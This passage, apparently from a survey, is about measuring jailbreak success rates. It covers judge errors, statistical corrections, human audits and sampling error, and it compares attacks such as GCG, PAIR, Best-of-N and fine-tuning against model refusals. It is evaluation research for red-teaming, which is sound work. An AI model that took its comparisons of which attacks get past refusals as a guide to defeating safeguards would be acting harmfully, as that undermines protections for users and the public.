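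The same thing can happen with two attacks on one model. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that meaningless suffixes may lead models to produce confused replies that judges often mistake for successes. They also cite a case where changing the judge reversed which of two models had the higher attack success rate. A rule-based judge counted an attack as successful on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but with a ChatGPT judge the rates were 64% and 36%.

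Recent checks against human labels have found very different error rates among automated judges. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that its group of judge models missed 16.4% of unsafe replies and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared the combined verdicts of three automated evaluators with 600 human labels. The evaluators missed 23.6% of successful attacks but flagged only 2.3% of failed ones. With these error rates, a true success rate of 20% would appear as 47% in the MLCommons benchmark and 17% in the leaderboard. The leaderboard's evaluators also missed more successes in biology (33%) than in cybersecurity (11.4%), so an attack that worked equally well in both subjects would look weaker in biology.

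### Correcting for the judge

If the judge's error rates are known, anyone can solve the equation for the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the result to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{\mathrm{ASR} - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}.$$

For the two systems above, this gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60, which are both 50%. The correction needs replies that people have labelled. It also needs a judge that does better than guessing, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval for the corrected estimate.

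*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction magnifies errors in the measured rate more as its denominator shrinks. A 5-point error becomes about 8 points when the denominator is 0.60 and 50 points when it is 0.10.

Reusing a judge's error rates from one system on another is also risky. Applying the first system's error rates to the second would give (0.60 − 0.16)/0.60, or 73%, widening a false gap of 14 points to 23. The result was worse in Fiedler's tests with biology questions, where a shared correction ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. For one judge, the correction's denominator was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's.

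Each combination of model and attack therefore needs its own labelled replies, which should resemble the ones in the benchmark. In the MLCommons benchmark, the labelled replies were probably harder to judge than the typical reply. The benchmark reports unsafe replies to 18.65% of attacked requests across all systems and attacks. If that is the judges' raw count, it is incompatible with judges who flag 37.9% of safe replies, and the correction would give a success rate of −42%.

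### A human audit of flagged replies

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is the most thorough comparison of judges with human ratings on replies produced by attacks. The researchers ran plain requests, GCG, a version of GCG that uses a judge's score as its reward, PAIR and Best-of-N on four open-weight models, with 100 HarmBench requests. People rated the replies from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful.

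The audit contains 6,642 labels, of which the researchers made 2,370 and hired labellers made 4,272. The figure of 6,442 that appears once in the paper is therefore a slip. The paper also seems to swap two percentages, giving 78% for the 1,437 harmful replies and 22% for the 5,205 harmless ones, when the counts imply the reverse.

For their main test, the researchers selected 2,746 replies, half harmful and half harmless, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. The four judges often did little better than that. HarmBench's classifier was 45% accurate on Llama-3.1-8B's replies to plain requests and 58% accurate on those of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma. Combining the judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them consistently gave the same wrong verdict.

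These results are less general than the title suggests. To save effort, people labelled only replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. StrongREJECT had therefore wrongly flagged every harmless reply in the test, and the test included almost none of the plain refusals that make up most of a typical evaluation. A judge that classified 900 plain refusals correctly but only half of 100 harder replies would still be 95% accurate overall. The audit tests judges on the harder replies, which matter most for success rates because false successes come from them. But it can't measure how many harmful replies StrongREJECT missed.

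Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, found much better performance on other human-labelled data. On 400 replies that included refusals, StrongREJECT agreed with people 89.5% of the time and HarmBench's classifier 88.3%. On another 330 replies without refusals, StrongREJECT reached 93.0%. The judge from JailbreakBench was 85.5% accurate on this second set, but only 64.7% of the replies it flagged were real successes. (Calling every reply a failure would have been 78% accurate.)

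Since both studies used the same HarmBench classifier, the difference must come mainly from the replies. Leaving out refusals doesn't seem to be enough to make judges perform no better than guessing, so the StrongREJECT filter is probably the main reason. The attacks may matter too, since Mu's second set came from a single model and had no GCG suffixes or Best-of-N prompts.

### False successes over many tries

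Best-of-N gained most from judge errors in the audit. In one comparison, it had the highest measured success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged replies that people confirmed.

Each extra try gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found that on the 20 requests hardest to break, one judge wrongly counted about 1.4% of replies as successes, and these made up almost all the successes it counted. If such errors were independent, an attack that never produced a harmful reply would appear to succeed on 51% of these requests after 50 tries and on 99.6% after 392.

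*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks* reached a milder conclusion about judge errors. Two people checked 400 replies flagged by the judge, StrongREJECT. They confirmed 59% of the flagged replies from single-reply tests and 54% of those that were the only flagged reply among many. Yet correcting for false positives lowered GCG's success rate on Gemma-3-1B with 50 replies only from 73% to 70%. Most successful runs contained several flagged replies, which are unlikely to all be false positives if the judge's errors are independent.

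That assumption is doubtful. If a judge misreads a request, it may make the same mistake on ten replies to it, and both the audit and *Escaping Alignment* found errors concentrated on particular requests. The drop of three points is probably too small. (The corrections for single replies also look too small. GCG's rate on the same model fell from 25% to 20%, but 59% of 25% is 15%.)

People could settle most cases by reading the flagged replies for each request until they find a real success. With 100 requests, this is a modest amount of work for most attacks, but it could take much longer for Best-of-N.

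### Refusal phrases, graded scores and correct answers

Papers disagree in part because they define success differently. Maple and colleagues couldn't always reproduce published success rates, partly because there is no standard definition. Success may mean that the model didn't refuse, that it made a real attempt to answer, or that its answer did what the request asked.

Matching refusal phrases tests only for the first of these. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) still uses it as its main measure, with a list of 30 phrases, because it costs nothing to run on about 215,000 replies. The paper also reports results from a language-model judge. Phrase matching counts a reply as a refusal if it apologises and then complies, and as a success if it politely changes the subject.

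Judging success by the absence of refusal phrases can distort comparisons of white-box attacks, because many of these attacks mainly suppress refusals. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks* found that StrongREJECT scores often fall into three groups: refusals below 0.1, compliant but incomplete or irrelevant replies at about 0.3–0.5, and harmful replies above 0.5. A judge that only checks for refusal phrases would count the whole middle group as successes. As GCG ran on Llama-3.1-8B, refusals became rarer, but the compliant replies didn't become more harmful.

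A graded score distinguishes these groups, but averaging can hide the differences between them. An attack that scores 0.5 on every request has the same average as one that scores 1 on half of them and 0 on the rest. If success means a score above 0.5, the first attack has a success rate of 0% and the second has 50%. Reporting both the average and the success rate avoids this ambiguity.

Neither measure shows that an answer is correct. Labellers in the human audit, for example, could mark malicious code as harmful even if it wouldn't run. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the difficulty of grading harmful answers by training models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics. They then broke the refusals with eight attacks and marked the answers. The tax is the relative loss of accuracy,

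$$\text{tax} = \frac{A_0 - A_1}{A_0},$$

where $A_0$ is the accuracy of the model without the refusal training and $A_1$ the accuracy under attack. All the attacks got past the refusals in mathematics, but accuracy fell by up to 92%.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports a tax near zero for fine-tuning and over 90% for attacks that rewrite the request, such as PAIR. Suppose both kinds of attack get an answer to 90% of requests, and the original model is right 80% of the time. Fine-tuning then yields correct answers to 72% of requests, and an attack with a 90% tax to about 7%. The paper also finds that the tax is considerably smaller in more capable models, so the gap may be narrower for the strongest models of 2026. PAIR's rewriting can also change a question's meaning, which might matter more in mathematics than in requests for general advice.

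### What the conditions require of white-box attacks

Chouldechova and colleagues leave out attacks that use a model's weights, but their two conditions extend to them fairly naturally.

A coherent comparison requires testing every attack on the same requests, and neither these requests nor paraphrases of them should appear in the training data of a fine-tuning attack or a soft prompt. A per-request suffix search has to use the test request itself, which is fair because a real attacker has the question too. The attacker doesn't have the answer, so neither the fine-tuning data nor the target opening should contain it.

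The attacks also need the same number of tries, and a try can be more than a new reply. Each checkpoint, random seed or setting that could have produced the counted success is another chance. Suppose an attacker tries several versions $v$ of an attack on $N$ requests, and $J_{iv}$ is 1 if version $v$ succeeds on request $i$. A study can report either

$$\max_v \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} J_{iv} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_v J_{iv}.$$

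The left-hand formula uses one version for all requests, while the right-hand one can use a different version for each request. If two versions each succeed on half of the requests, but on opposite halves, the left-hand formula gives 50% and the right-hand one gives 100%. TamperBench follows the left-hand formula, but with a graded score, and takes the best of 40 fine-tuning configurations for each model. Kuo and colleagues follow the right-hand formula when they count successes for removing a refusal direction, with up to 96 settings per request.

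Readers can convert between these counts only if the researchers have kept the individual results. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the existing records weren't detailed enough. *AdversariaLLM* makes this easier by evaluating the attack at every step, storing the exact tokens or vectors the model received, and recording the computation used for the search separately from that used for sampling replies. Its companion package contains 13 judges, so a team can rescore old replies with the judge that another paper used.

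If an attack uses a judge during its search, a different judge should score the results. Otherwise, the attack gets credit for exploiting the first judge's mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues found that using different judges to select a reply and to score it made only a modest difference. But the two judges had the same design and similar training data, so they probably shared many mistakes.

Finally, the model's answers have to remain competent after the attack. Nikolić and colleagues' method suits white-box comparisons well because it can apply the same test to a suffix, a soft prompt and a fine-tuned model. Researchers could train a model to refuse cooking questions, attack it in all three ways, and grade its answers about eggs. The data used in the fine-tuning attack should contain no cooking facts.

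### Sampling error on 100 requests

Many studies use about 100 requests. If these are a random sample of the requests that matter, the standard error of a success rate $p$ on $n$ requests is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A measured rate of 50% on 100 requests has a standard error of 5 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 60%. The difference between two such rates from separate samples has a standard error of about 7 points, so a gap of less than 14 points could easily be chance.

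Comparing the attacks request by request can reduce this error without any new experiments. Suppose attack A succeeds on 60 of 100 requests and attack B on 50 of the same 100, as follows:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 48 | 12 |
| A fails | 2 | 38 |

The 86 requests on which the attacks agree provide no evidence about which one is better. Of the other 14, A alone succeeds on 12 and B alone on 2. If the attacks were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time. A test that treats the results as two separate samples would give a probability of about 16% for a gap this large, and most researchers would dismiss the difference as noise.

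If $b$ and $c$ are the numbers of requests on which only A or only B succeeds, the standard error of the difference is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

This gives 3.6 points, about half of the 7 points for separate samples. Pairing helps only if the same requests tend to be hard for both attacks. If success with A made success with B no more likely, their results would differ on about 50 requests and pairing would gain nothing. This may often be true of very different attacks, such as a suffix search and fine-tuning, but a table like the one above is enough to check.

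Maple and colleagues send each system the same 264 requests with and without an attack, so their data allow a paired analysis. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a study of defences that screen prompts, uses unpaired tests for its overall comparisons. When both sides of a comparison use the same prompts, a paired test could detect smaller differences.

Sampling more replies doesn't replace testing more requests. Fifty replies to each of 100 requests give a good estimate of how often each request works, but they aren't 5,000 independent observations, and another 100 requests could give quite a different rate. Halving the error from the choice of requests takes 400 requests. But a larger sample doesn't correct the judge's mistakes. With 10,000 requests, the two equally vulnerable systems in Chouldechova and colleagues' example would still show success rates of about 46% and 60%, each with a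 confidence interval only about two percentage points wide.
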